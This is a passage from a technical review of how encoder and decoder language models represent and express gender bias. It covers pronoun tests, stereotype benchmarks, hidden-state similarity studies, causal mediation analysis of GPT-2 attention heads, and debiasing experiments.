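| Encoder, 1 billion | 68.2 ± 1.7 | 65.8 ± 3.1 |
| Decoder, 1 billion | 56.7 ± 1.8 | 52.1 ± 3.2 |

The ± figures are standard errors. A gap between two models needs to be about twice their combined standard error for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The encoder's 15-point lead at 400 million parameters is well above that threshold. Retraining that encoder as a decoder eliminated the lead.

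These scores come closer to measuring stereotypes than the pronoun shares do, because a model that relies on stereotypes should do worse on the gotcha sentences than on the rest. The standard errors imply that the gotcha set contains half of the 480 sentences with male or female pronouns, so the score on the other half can be calculated. The 1-billion-parameter decoder scores about 60% on that half and 52% on the gotcha sentences, while the encoder of the same size scores about 67.5% and 66%. At 400 million parameters, the gap is about 5 points for the decoder and 1 point for the encoder.

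The larger decoders may therefore rely on stereotypes more than the encoders do, but the evidence is weak because the 8-point gap has a standard error of about 4.5. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* warns that the test can demonstrate bias in a system but cannot prove its absence, so the small gaps don't show that the encoders are unbiased.

### Filling a gap and scoring a whole sentence

In the pronoun experiment, Weller and colleagues did not score encoders and decoders in the same way. The encoders filled a mask at the position of the pronoun. For the decoders, which cannot use the words after a gap to fill it, the team wrote out the sentence with each pronoun and took the version with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

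perplexity = P(sentence)^(−1/N)

Here N is the number of tokens. If the versions have the same number of tokens, the one with the lowest perplexity is the most probable.

Both methods would rank the pronouns the same way if a model's probability estimates were perfect, because the probability of "he" given all the other words is proportional to the probability of the whole sentence with "he" in it. Real models' estimates are imperfect, and a decoder's total depends on its predictions for every word after the pronoun, so the two rankings can differ.

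Take the sentence "The mechanic called the customer because … had finished the repair", with these invented probabilities:

| Pronoun | Encoder: pronoun at the mask | Decoder: pronoun after "because" | Decoder: remaining words | Decoder: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.0060 |
| she | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.020 | 0.0030 |
| they | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.012 | 0.0042 |

The encoder chooses "they". The decoder also gives "they" the highest probability after "because", but the experiment would record its choice as "he", since "had finished the repair" is less probable after "they" than after "he". This could happen if the training text mostly used "they" for groups, so that the model gave more probability to a different kind of continuation. The first six words are the same in every version, so they do not affect the ranking.

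The scoring method could therefore account for some of the difference between encoders and decoders. It might also explain why encoders seemed to become more like decoders after retraining, since their scoring method presumably changed along with their objective. But it cannot explain everything. The original 150-million-parameter encoder and the one made from a decoder gave very different results, although both should have been scored by filling masks. The 400-million-parameter decoder and the one made from an encoder differ by 14 points in their male share, although both were scored by perplexity.

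The objective and attention pattern can change which pronouns a model chooses, but the direction depends on size and training history.

The experiment also examines only the models' outputs, not where the hidden states encode gender, although the paired models would suit a layer-by-layer probe. All the models have at most 1 billion parameters, and none went through the instruction tuning and preference training that turn a decoder into a chatbot. The only neutral pronoun in the test was "they".

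### Stereotype tests designed for masked words

The same scoring problem affects two of the benchmarks in the encoder study. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) was built to test masked-word models such as BERT for nine kinds of bias. It contains 1,508 pairs of sentences written by crowdworkers in the United States. In each pair, one sentence is about a historically disadvantaged group and the other is about an advantaged group, and only the words that identify the group differ.

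For an encoder, the test masks each of the shared words in turn and adds up the log probabilities, a formula that *Evaluation of Social Biases in Recent Large Pre-Trained Models* (2023) sets out. A decoder's usual sentence score is a different sum:

encoder score = Σ log P(shared word | all other words)

decoder score = Σ log P(any word | the words before it)

The invented pair "Nursing is a good job for women" and "Nursing is a good job for men" shows how the two scores differ. The encoder score measures how well "nursing", "job" and the other shared words fit with "women" or "men", and leaves out the probability of the group word itself. In the decoder score, the shared words cancel out because they all come before the group word and so have the same probability in both sentences. The result depends only on whether "women" or "men" is the more likely last word, which partly reflects how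 common each word is in that kind of phrase. Leaving the group word out of the decoder score would not help, because the two sentences would then tie.

If the group word comes first, as in "Women make good nurses", the later words do count toward a decoder's score. Word order therefore affects how much a stereotype influences the score in a way that it does not for an encoder.

StereoSet has a similar difficulty. Part of it gives a sentence with a blank and several words to fill it, so testing a decoder again requires scoring each completed sentence.

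Researchers can still run these tests on decoders. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes CrowS-Pairs as compatible with decoders through log-probability scoring, but adds that newer model families may need adaptations. Comparing scores between encoders and decoders is harder, because they are calculated with different formulas. BERT-base scored 58 on CrowS-Pairs in the encoder study, but a decoder that scored 62 would not necessarily be more biased. Comparing one decoder before and after debiasing avoids this problem, because both scores come from the same formula.

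## Gender and occupation words in BERT and Llama 2, before and after debiasing

The Ettin experiments compared only the models' outputs, whereas Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states in *A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models*. They measured how close gender words lie to occupation words in BERT-large and Llama 2, each in an ordinary and a debiased version. They concluded that debiasing narrows the gap between female and male words on this measure, and does so similarly in the encoder and the decoder.

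Measuring the similarity between the hidden states at "man" and "plumber" in "The man works as a plumber" is simple in BERT, where each hidden state can reflect the other word. In Llama 2, a decoder, the hidden state at "man" cannot reflect "plumber" because that word comes later, so the similarity would not mean the same thing as in BERT.

### How WinoDec gets round the obstacle

Nizhnichenkov and colleagues' solution is to state each pairing of an occupation and a gendered word twice, in opposite orders. Their dataset, WinoDec, has 4,000 items such as "The firefighter is a man. The man is a firefighter." It combines 100 occupations, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, with 20 male and 20 female words such as "husband" and "wife".

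Each item contains four possible pairs of a gender word and an occupation word:

| Pair | Can the gender word reflect the occupation? | Can the occupation word reflect the gender? |
|---|---|---|
| First "man", first "firefighter" | Yes | No |
| Second "man", first "firefighter" | Yes | No |
| First "man", second "firefighter" | Yes, through the first "firefighter" | Yes |
| Second "man", second "firefighter" | Yes, through the first "firefighter" | Yes |

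Influence runs both ways only in the last two pairs, and these are the ones the study uses.

By the second "firefighter", the text has already stated that the firefighter is a man, so the hidden state there can contain gender information copied from the text as well as any learned association. The copying should largely cancel out in comparisons between genders if Llama 2 copies "man" and "woman" equally well, but the study does not test whether it does. The first "firefighter" avoids this problem because it comes before any gender word, but the study leaves it out of its comparisons.

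### Other places to read a decoder

Researchers who need one vector for a whole text usually take the last token's hidden state or the average over all tokens. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) also tested giving the model the text twice and averaging over the second copy, where every token can draw on the complete first copy. The scores below are Mistral-7B's averages over a set of text-comparison tasks, without extra training for these tasks. Mistral-7B is a decoder about the same size as the Llama 2 model.

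| Where to read | What it can miss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Information from earlier in the text that the model has not gathered there | 32.5 |
| Average over all tokens | Later context, which is absent from the early tokens' vectors | 45.9 |
| Average over a second copy | Which word a signal comes from | 55.1 |

With Llama-2-7B, repeating the text raised the score for averaging across tokens from 44.7 to 50.3. Using only the last token scored worst, even though that token has access to the whole text. In a test with artificial sentences, Springer and colleagues found that adding one random token to the end was enough to make this method unreliable.

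With the last token or the plain average, researchers also cannot tell which word a signal comes from, so they cannot see how "man" relates to "plumber". They could if they repeated the sentence ("The man works as a plumber. The man works as a plumber.") and read the two words in the second copy without averaging. This would let them use the same natural sentences for Llama 2 as for BERT. Repetition takes about twice the computation, and since the model can predict the second copy by copying the first, the hidden states there may partly reflect copying.

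In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) gave decoders prompts that mention the same first name before and after an occupation. Because decoders represent each word using only the text up to that point, only the second mention can reflect the occupation. The difference between the two representations combines the occupation's effect with any effect of the name's new position.

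When a tokenizer splits a word, researchers also have to choose which piece to read. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the options by how well the hidden states predicted human ratings of words as pleasant or unpleasant. In Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.86 for the last piece, 0.79 for the average of the pieces and 0.41 for the first. The last piece was also best in the other three decoders tested, as expected, since a decoder's first piece cannot reflect the rest of the word. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues do not report which piece they used, and the choice could matter for long job titles.

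The comparison uses the last layer of both models, but that layer has a different role in each architecture. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained small transformers of the same design on the same data with different objectives. In the left-to-right model, each token's vector lost information about that token from layer to layer and gained information about the next one. In the masked-word model, information about the token itself returned in the top two layers.

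In Llama 2, the last-layer vector at "man" may therefore carry more information about what follows "man" than about the word itself. In WinoDec, a full stop follows the first "man" and the second "firefighter", but "is" follows the second "man". This difference alone could give the two arrangements different similarities.

### What the study compared

Nizhnichenkov and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders, BERT-large and a version of it that Webster and colleagues had trained with CDA, to predict which candidates a recruitment system had shortlisted. They used 60,000 examples, each combining a job description with a candidate's skills, education, gender and other details. Both models reached 97% accuracy. The tests used candidates for HR and plumber jobs, and 40 artificial pairs of sentences that differed only in the gender word.

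The study treated Llama-2-7B as the ordinary decoder and its chat version as the debiased one, because the chat version had received preference training for safety.

The closeness of two words is the cosine similarity of their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. (Zhang and colleagues avoid it because they consider it unreliable for hidden states.) Each test yields one set of similarities for female words and one for male words, which the study compared with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

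D = max over x of |F_female(x) − F_male(x)|

F(x) is the share of similarities at or below x. If 60% of the male similarities and 35% of the female ones lie below some value, D is at least 0.25. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It has no sign, so it does not show which gender is closer to the occupation.

### The gap between female and male words

The group sizes in the table are calculations from the design and the reported statistics.

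| Model and test | Similarities per gender | D, ordinary model | D, debiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, HR | 527 | 0.260 | 0.129 |
| BERT-large, plumber | 50 | 0.520 | 0.160 |
| BERT-large, artificial sentences | 20 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| Llama 2, both words in second sentence, female-typed jobs | 1,000 | 0.258 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2, both words in second sentence, male-typed jobs | 1,000 | 0.223 | 0.167 |
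| Llama 2, gender word in first sentence, female-typed jobs | 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| Llama 2, gender word in first sentence, male-typed jobs | 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.078 |

D fell in six of the seven comparisons. The exception is Llama 2 with the gender word in the first sentence, where the gap for female-typed jobs grew from one that chance could explain (p = 0.18) to one that it probably could not (p = 0.002).

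The study tests whether each gap differs from zero, but not whether the change between the two models could be due to chance. If the similarities were independent, two D values from groups of 1,000 would need to differ by roughly 0.06 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The drop from 0.258 to 0.151 is well above that, and the drop from 0.223 to 0.167 is just below it. The two changes in the other arrangement, including the increase, could easily be due to chance. But the similarities are not fully independent, because each group of 1,000 uses only 20 gender words. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues found that these words formed clusters in the ordinary Llama 2, some closer to the occupations than others, so a different word list might give different gaps.

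None of the differences on the artificial sentences was statistically significant. With 20 similarities per gender, D would have to reach 0.45 to be significant. The ordinary BERT's gap of 0.250 is nearly the same size as the largest gap in Llama 2, which was highly significant because the sample was bigger. A test this small could easily have missed artificial shifts introduced by debiasing, so the null result is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that there were none.

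### Are these gaps stereotypes?

Some of the gaps run against the stereotype. In the ordinary BERT, "female" was closer than "male" to "HR", which fits the stereotype, but also to "plumber", which doesn't. Similarly, when both words were in the second sentence, Llama 2 placed female words closer than male words to both female-typed and male-typed jobs.

In these models, female words may be closer than male words to job titles in general. Debiasing could then shrink every gap in the table without weakening any link between particular jobs and a gender. A test for stereotypes would have to check whether female words are closer by a larger margin for nurses than for firefighters. The D values cannot show this because they have no sign.

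### Do the two architectures change in the same way?

The study compares one encoder, BERT, with one decoder, Llama 2. BERT's treatment targeted gender words directly, while Llama 2's chat training taught it to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests, and any effect on gender was one of many. If the gaps shrank by similar amounts, architecture might make no difference, or the difference in treatment might have offset its effect.

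Chat training clearly changed more than the gender gap. For male words and female-typed jobs in the second sentence, D between the ordinary and the chat model is 0.431, well above the 0.258 between the genders in the ordinary model. Measuring word pairs unrelated to gender would show how much of this shift is a general side effect. In the study's favour, D stays the same if training only stretches or squeezes all the similarities by the same rule, so the smaller gender gap must reflect some change in how the female and male values overlap.

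According to *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025), Webster and colleagues trained their counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) version of BERT-large from scratch, so CDA may not account for every difference in the BERT comparison. The comparison in the encoder study has the same weakness.

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) ran a fairer test in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* by giving an encoder and a decoder the same treatment. They continued training BERT-base and GPT-2, an early decoder from OpenAI, on CDA text. They measured associations in the hidden states with SEAT, which also uses cosine similarity but compares whole sentences. For example, SEAT checks whether sentences with female words are closer to sentences about family than to sentences about careers, relative to sentences with male words. A score of 0 means no association.

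| Model | SEAT, before → after CDA | StereoSet, % stereotyped choices (ideal 50), before → after CDA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.620 → 0.722 | 60.3 → 59.6 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 → 0.480 | 62.7 → 64.0 |

The average association became stronger in both models after debiasing, the opposite of what Nizhnichenkov and colleagues found. The StereoSet scores changed only slightly, and in different directions. SEAT may not work properly on GPT-2, since it detected no significant gender bias there before debiasing, and Meade and colleagues question its reliability for that reason. Still, Meade and colleagues' results don't support the idea that debiasing reliably weakens these associations in both architectures.

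Newer evidence also casts doubt on treating a chat model as a debiased one. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B with and without instruction tuning, and the two versions scored almost the same on SEAT (0.93 and 0.90) and StereoSet (69.4% and 68.5% stereotyped choices). The WinoDec experiment used a different model and different measures, so the smaller gap in Llama 2's chat version may be real, but it does not seem to be a general effect of this kind of training.

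Nizhnichenkov and colleagues did not measure whether either debiased model produces fairer outputs, and recommend that future studies do. Their results therefore cannot show that changes in hidden states explain successful debiasing. The experiments with a frozen RoBERTa had already shown that outputs can improve without such changes. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found a similar mismatch for race. Instruction-tuned models treated mortgage applicants of different races alike but retained racial associations in their hidden states.

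## Which parts of a decoder carry gender: GPT-2, first names and step-by-step reasoning

The comparison of BERT and Llama 2 covered only hidden states. To find out which parts of a decoder produce a gendered pronoun, researchers have to intervene on those parts. The first detailed work of this kind on gender used GPT-2, a model from 2019. The standard small version has only 117 million parameters, so researchers could test its components one by one. They have since applied the method to much larger models, including ones that take images.

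### Splitting the effect of one word

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrows its method from the statistics of cause and effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects their recovery. The drug then has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, the component under test to the aspirin, and the choice of pronoun to the recovery.

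In the paper's example, the prompt is "The nurse said that". The model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. The measure of bias is the ratio

y = P(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / P(stereotypical pronoun)

which comes to 0.14 here. With "man" in place of "nurse", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%, so y became 13.1. Vig and colleagues then define three effects:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

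direct effect = y(man, component as it was for "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, component as it was for "man") / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect in the example is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. A swap intervention on one component gives that component's indirect effect. If the swap alone doubled y from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1.

These effects do not isolate stereotypes. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a y of 1 for "nurse", but it should still predict "he" for "man". If its y for "man" were also 13.1, its total effect would be about 12. A component with a large indirect effect may therefore carry gender information from the word "man", a gender association with "nurse", or both. Across 169 professions, the logarithm of the total effect correlated only moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is.

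### Neurons and attention heads in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues first replaced neurons, meaning single numbers in the hidden state at the profession word. The neurons with the most effect were in the input vectors and the first layer. The effect then dropped, apart from a slight rise in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, the top 4% of neurons had as much effect as all of them together. But single neurons had very little effect on their own. Their separate effects added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all of them were replaced at once.

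The values near the top of the model are low partly because GPT-2 predicts the pronoun from the hidden state at "that". After the last attention step, information at "nurse" can no longer reach "that", so replacing the final hidden state at "nurse" cannot change the predicted pronoun.

To study attention heads, the team used sentences from WinoBias, a test set in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The team changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect passed through each head's attention from the pronoun to the earlier words.

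*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, a shorter account of the same experiments by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, lists the most influential of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. The top three are heads 8 and 10 in layer 5 and head 6 in layer 4, counting from 0. In a sample sentence, one attended to the worker who fits the stereotype, one to the words just after that worker, and one to the other worker. Changing ten heads was enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six the search picked were all in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the model.

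Vig and colleagues also tried the method on encoders, with mixed results. In BERT-large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the continuations but not under another. The team suspects that scoring explains the difference from GPT-2, because an encoder has no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words.

The neuron effects in BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa declined more or less gradually towards zero, without GPT-2's sharp drop after the input vectors. This is compatible with the encoder study's finding that gender was easiest to extract from the last layer. A probe can extract gender from the final hidden state at "nurse" even though that state can no longer affect a prediction elsewhere in the sentence.

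### Three searches through the same 144 heads

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, searched GPT-2 small again to see whether different methods would find the same heads. They used 5,083 prompts of the "The nurse said that" kind and changed each head's output only at the last word, where the model predicts the pronoun. The three methods were:

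- **Mediation analysis**, which tests each head separately and keeps the ten with the largest indirect effects.
- **Automated circuit discovery (ACDC)**, which goes through the connections between components and removes each one whose removal barely affects the gap between the pronouns' probabilities.
- **DiffMask+**, the team's own method, which learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every head. The weight sets how far the head's output moves towards its value for the opposite gender. Training favours a large change in the pronoun, few active heads and little change to the model's other predictions.

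Five of the top ten heads were the same in all three searches. DiffMask+ picked four that neither of the other methods found, perhaps because only it penalises side effects on other predictions. All three methods found heads mostly in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found them in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues attribute this difference to the sentences used, since working out whom a pronoun refers to may use different heads from predicting a pronoun after "The nurse said that".

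They then retrained only the selected heads on about 26,000 sentences with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. The bias columns in the table give the percentage of cases where the model preferred the stereotyped version, so 50 is ideal. The perplexity is for Wikipedia text, and lower is better.

| Part retrained | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Profession prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
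| None | 23.7 | 58 | 63 | 84 |
| Whole model | 34.2 | 59 | 60 | 82 |
| Last four attention layers | 26.7 | 58 | 60 | 81 |
| Ten random heads | 27.7 | 58 | 61 | 83 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 27.6 | 56 | 62 | 82 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 27.8 | 55 | 62 | 81 |

Selecting the heads helped on CrowS-Pairs, where retraining random heads gave no improvement. On WinoBias, random heads did slightly better than the selected ones. On the profession prompts, which the team had used to find the heads, retraining the DiffMask+ heads worked no better than retraining all of the last four attention layers. Retraining ten heads, whether selected or random, damaged the model's general predictions much less than retraining the whole model. Even in the best result on the profession prompts, 81% of the model's choices were still stereotyped. The searches evidently found heads that affect the pronoun,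 but the results give little reason to think that retraining those heads is a good way to remove the bias.

Yang and colleagues, whose BERT results came up with the encoder study, applied the same analysis to GPT-2 small. They multiplied each head's output by a number m, set to 1, and calculated how a small change in m would affect the SEAT association score:

bias score of a head = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m

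A head with a positive score strengthens the association, and one with a negative score weakens it. Heads with positive scores appeared in all layers of both GPT-2 and BERT, but GPT-2 had more heads with clearly negative scores.

As a check, the team took 500 sentences such as "women are emotional", swapped the gender word, and compared how strongly the trait word attended to the gender word in each version. In both models, the heads with positive scores attended more strongly in the stereotyped version, while the other heads showed no significant difference. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that an encoder and a decoder of the same size have similar biased heads, although SEAT may not work properly on GPT-2.

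The studies disagree about which layers carry gender largely because they look at different positions in the sentence, and the answer depends on the position. Changes at the profession word matter most in early layers, before other words have drawn on it. At the position where the model makes its prediction, changes matter most in late layers, after that information has arrived there. *The Devil Is in the Neurons* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an encoder result that fits this account. It examined RoBERTa at the masked word, which is where the model makes its prediction, and found the neurons behind several social biases mostly in the deepest layers.

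### First names in four newer decoders

A first name suggests a gender without stating it, so it falls between gender information and gender association. An and colleagues measured how four decoders with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters represent 470 names. They first found a gender direction, the direction along which paired words such as "she" and "he" differ most consistently. To find it, they used nine word pairs and averaged each word's hidden states over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts. The direction accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation in the differences within pairs, compared with 18% for random word pairs in Llama-3.1-8B.

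A name's gender score is then the dot product n · g, where n is the average hidden state at the name and g is the gender direction. To check the score, the team trained a classifier to predict whether most people with a name are women. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was right 75.2% of the time using the score alone and 75.5% using the whole hidden state. In Mistral-7B, the gap was wider, with 67.8% for the score and 74.0% for the hidden state.

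The gender scores correlate with real statistics, but the models' answers correlate with them more strongly. Llama's gender score for a name correlated at 0.65 with the share of women among people in the US with that name. When the team asked Llama whether someone with that name was male or female, the probability of "female" correlated at 0.87 with the same share. For Mistral, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.91. The models evidently have more information about names than the gender score captures.

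Occupations also shift the score. After a sentence identifying Jody as a nurse, the hidden state at "Jody" moves in the female direction, and after "comedian" it moves in the male direction. The shift was largest for names common among both women and men.

The team then took 270 biographies for each of the 28 occupations from *Bias in Bios*, the set of biographies used in the encoder study, with names and pronouns removed. They inserted each of the 470 names in turn and prompted the model for the person's occupation, which made more than 3.5 million prompts per model. Because the rest of the biography stayed the same, any difference in the model's output between names must come from the names themselves.

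Llama recognised dietitians more often when they had feminine names (a correlation of 0.68) and pastors more often when they had masculine ones (−0.55). An and colleagues compared these correlations with an internal measure, the correlation between a name's gender score and the probability the model gave to the right occupation:

| Occupation, Llama-3.1-8B | Femininity of name and correct answers | Gender score and probability of occupation |
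|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Paralegal | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| Professor | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Across all 28 occupations, the two columns have a correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral, so the hidden states give some indication of where the outputs are biased. But they can be misleading for individual occupations. Someone relying on them would miss the strong bias for nurses and wrongly expect bias for professors.

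There are several possible reasons. A single direction leaves out part of what the model represents about a name. Names also differ in ethnicity and in how common they are, and both could affect the model's occupation guess. The comparison is also only a correlation across names. Changing only the gender component of a name's hidden state would test more directly whether the model uses it to choose an occupation.

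An and colleagues used the same biographies as the encoder study, but they removed the pronouns and did not compare layers, so their experiment is not a replication.

### Names and writing style across the layers of Llama 3.2

Van Koevering and Field (2026) include a layer-by-layer measurement in *It's How You Ask*, which tests whether models write different emails and job applications for people who phrase their requests in ways more common among women. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of several hundred real requests in two styles, one with more hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and words like "we", and one more direct. They also added an instruction to sign off with one of the ten most common female or ten most common male names in the 1990 US census.

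They then trained probes on each of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B, a decoder, using the hidden state averaged over all tokens of the request. With two classes, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5.

| What the probe predicts | Layer 0 (input vectors) | Best layer | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | about 0.50 | 0.988 (layer 5) | above 0.960 |
| Gender of the sign-off name | about 0.50 | 0.717 (layer 5) | mostly 0.61 to 0.68 |

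The gender of the name is easiest to detect early in the model and somewhat harder later. But the averaging probably explains much of the large gap between name and style. Style affects words throughout the request, while a name occupies only one or a few tokens, so averaging dilutes it. A probe at the name or at the last token might detect the name's gender much better.

The values at layer 0 are also odd, because an average of input vectors should already differ between texts that contain "maybe" and "we" and texts that do not. The probe may have failed there for a technical reason, such as the small size of the input vectors, so the jump between layers 0 and 1 is not good evidence about how the model processes gender. With only 20 names, the same ones probably appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could score above chance by recognising individual names.

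Requests in the style associated with women received less formal and generally simpler answers. The gender of the sign-off name had practically no effect, which Van Koevering and Field connect to the weak signal in the hidden states. They argue that the network does not pass the name's gender on to the output. However, they state that their results come from GPT-4 unless they name another model, so the answers and the hidden states in this comparison appear to come from different models. Names can matter in other tasks, as the biographies showed.

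### Does reasoning step by step reduce the bias?

Newer models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can prompt this by adding "Let's think step by step". Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested whether step-by-step reasoning reduces gender bias in five decoders with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One of them, QwQ, was specially trained to reason.

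They converted four bias tests into multiple-choice questions with a stereotyped answer, a counter-stereotyped answer and an "unknown" option. The questions never give enough information to choose between the first two, so "unknown" is always correct. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model chose "unknown", first without and then with reasoning.

| Model | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
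|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 → 76 | 22 → 31 | 32 → 40 | 46 → 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 64 → 95 | 65 → 79 | 60 → 60 | 69 → 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 97 | 95 → 93 | 82 → 75 | 71 → 74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.9 → 99.9 | 97 → 93 | 78 → 69 | 92 → 90 |
| QwQ | 97 → 99 | 85 → 68 | 64 → 64 | 78 → 77 |

Reasoning helped Llama and Mistral, which often took a side without it. The Qwen models already chose "unknown" most of the time, and reasoning more often made them worse. (The paper's text describes QwQ's rate as falling consistently, but its own figures show a small rise on BBQ and no change on StereoSet.)

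A second score compares stereotyped with counter-stereotyped answers. For QwQ on StereoSet, it doubled from 0.35 to 0.70 with reasoning, which means the stereotyped share of those two kinds of answer rose from about 67% to 85%. The scores are hard to compare between model families because they seem to treat "unknown" answers differently. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 0.66 on StereoSet is possible only if the calculation leaves them out, whereas the Llama and Mistral scores on CrowS-Pairs seem to include them. For Llama and Mistral, choosing "unknown" more often would therefore lower the score even if the remaining answers were just as stereotyped.

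Some of the gains may come from memorization. Pearman and colleagues found passages from other BBQ questions word for word in the models' reasoning, which suggests that the test was in the training data. But memorization cannot easily explain all the improvement, because Llama and Mistral also improved on SocioEconomicQA, which came out after their training data ended.

To see whether reasoning changed the models internally, the team trained probes on four layers of each model. The probes predicted which type of answer the model would choose (stereotyped, counter-stereotyped or unknown), not anyone's gender. Most predicted the choice well, and the few that did badly were all in the earliest layers. With reasoning, the predictions generally got worse for Qwen2.5-7B and QwQ but better for Qwen2.5-32B.

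The probes do not establish Pearman and colleagues' conclusion that gender bias remains in the hidden states and that reasoning corrects only the output. A model has to represent its answer before giving it, so a probe could also predict its choice among three options on a geography quiz. A probe should be accurate even on a model that had become fair and chose "unknown" for good reasons, provided the model still gave enough other answers to train the probe. Pearman and colleagues also acknowledge that overlap between training and test data may have inflated the probe results.

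Their attention measurements are more specific to bias. In the Qwen models, certain groups of heads attended more to whichever option the model chose, stereotyped or counter-stereotyped. Reasoning made this attention more balanced overall. The team did not test whether changing the heads changed the answers, so it is unclear whether the heads cause the choice or reflect it.

### Is there a rise towards the last layer?

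None of these decoder studies shows the encoder pattern, in which gender becomes harder to extract through most of the network but is easiest to extract in the last layer. The Llama-3.2-3B study comes closest to testing this directly, and its maximum is at layer 5. In GPT-2, the neurons at the profession word have most of their effect in the early layers, but that experiment measures influence on a pronoun, not how easily a probe can read gender.

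The Llama result does not refute the encoder pattern either, because the gender signals differ. A biography of a woman may contain "she" and "her" in several sentences, and these pronouns state her gender and help the model predict later words, whereas a sign-off name appears once and only suggests a gender. The measures also differ, since the encoder study used compression and Van Koevering and Field used accuracy on an average over tokens.

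Whether a decoder shows a late rise in gender information probably also depends on the word it is about to write. It calculates the next word's probabilities directly from the final hidden state at the last token. When Llama-3.1-8B answers whether Jody is male or female, that state must therefore contain the information behind the answer. Its answers to such questions had a correlation of 0.87 with real name statistics. At the end of an email request, the next word is unlikely to depend on gender, so the final hidden state may contain less information about it.

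A proper replication would run the original biographies through a decoder, with and without pronouns, and calculate compression at the last token in every layer. Ending each biography with the same short question about gender or occupation would show how much the pattern depends on the word that comes next.

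## Fine-tuning Llama, Mistral and Gemma against gender bias

In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states and outputs on the same text before and after debiasing, which none of the decoder experiments discussed so far did. They fine-tuned three decoders to be less biased. The models' completions became much more neutral, but gender associations remained in their hidden states. The title slightly overstates this result, because those associations did weaken somewhat.

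The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. "Before fine-tuning" therefore refers to finished chat models, and the fine-tuning followed whatever their developers had already done about bias.

### Scoring the completions

Each prompt combines one of six neutral descriptions of a person with an item from a list, such as one of 14 professions ("My friend is a nurse") or 16 sports ("This person loves boxing"). Months, languages, diseases and colours serve as controls, since a sentence such as "A person I met has asthma" should not suggest a gender.

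No prompt states a gender, so any female signal at the end of "My friend is a nurse" must be an association.

Each model completed every prompt ten times, which gives 60 completions per profession. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled each one female, male or neutral, going only by explicit signs such as "she" or "mother", and the team checked some of the labels by hand. The output score of a profession is

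bias = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

Suppose 48 of the 60 completions for "nurse" are female, 3 are male and 9 are neutral. The score is (48 − 3) / 60 = 0.75. It would be 1 if all were female and −1 if all were male.

A model might also write "she" for everyone, which would raise every score without distinguishing nurses from electricians. To allow for this, the team calculated how far the professions lie from their own mean μ:

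polarisation = average of |bias − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

If every profession scored 0.75, polarisation would be 0. If half scored 0.75 and half −0.75, it would be 0.75.

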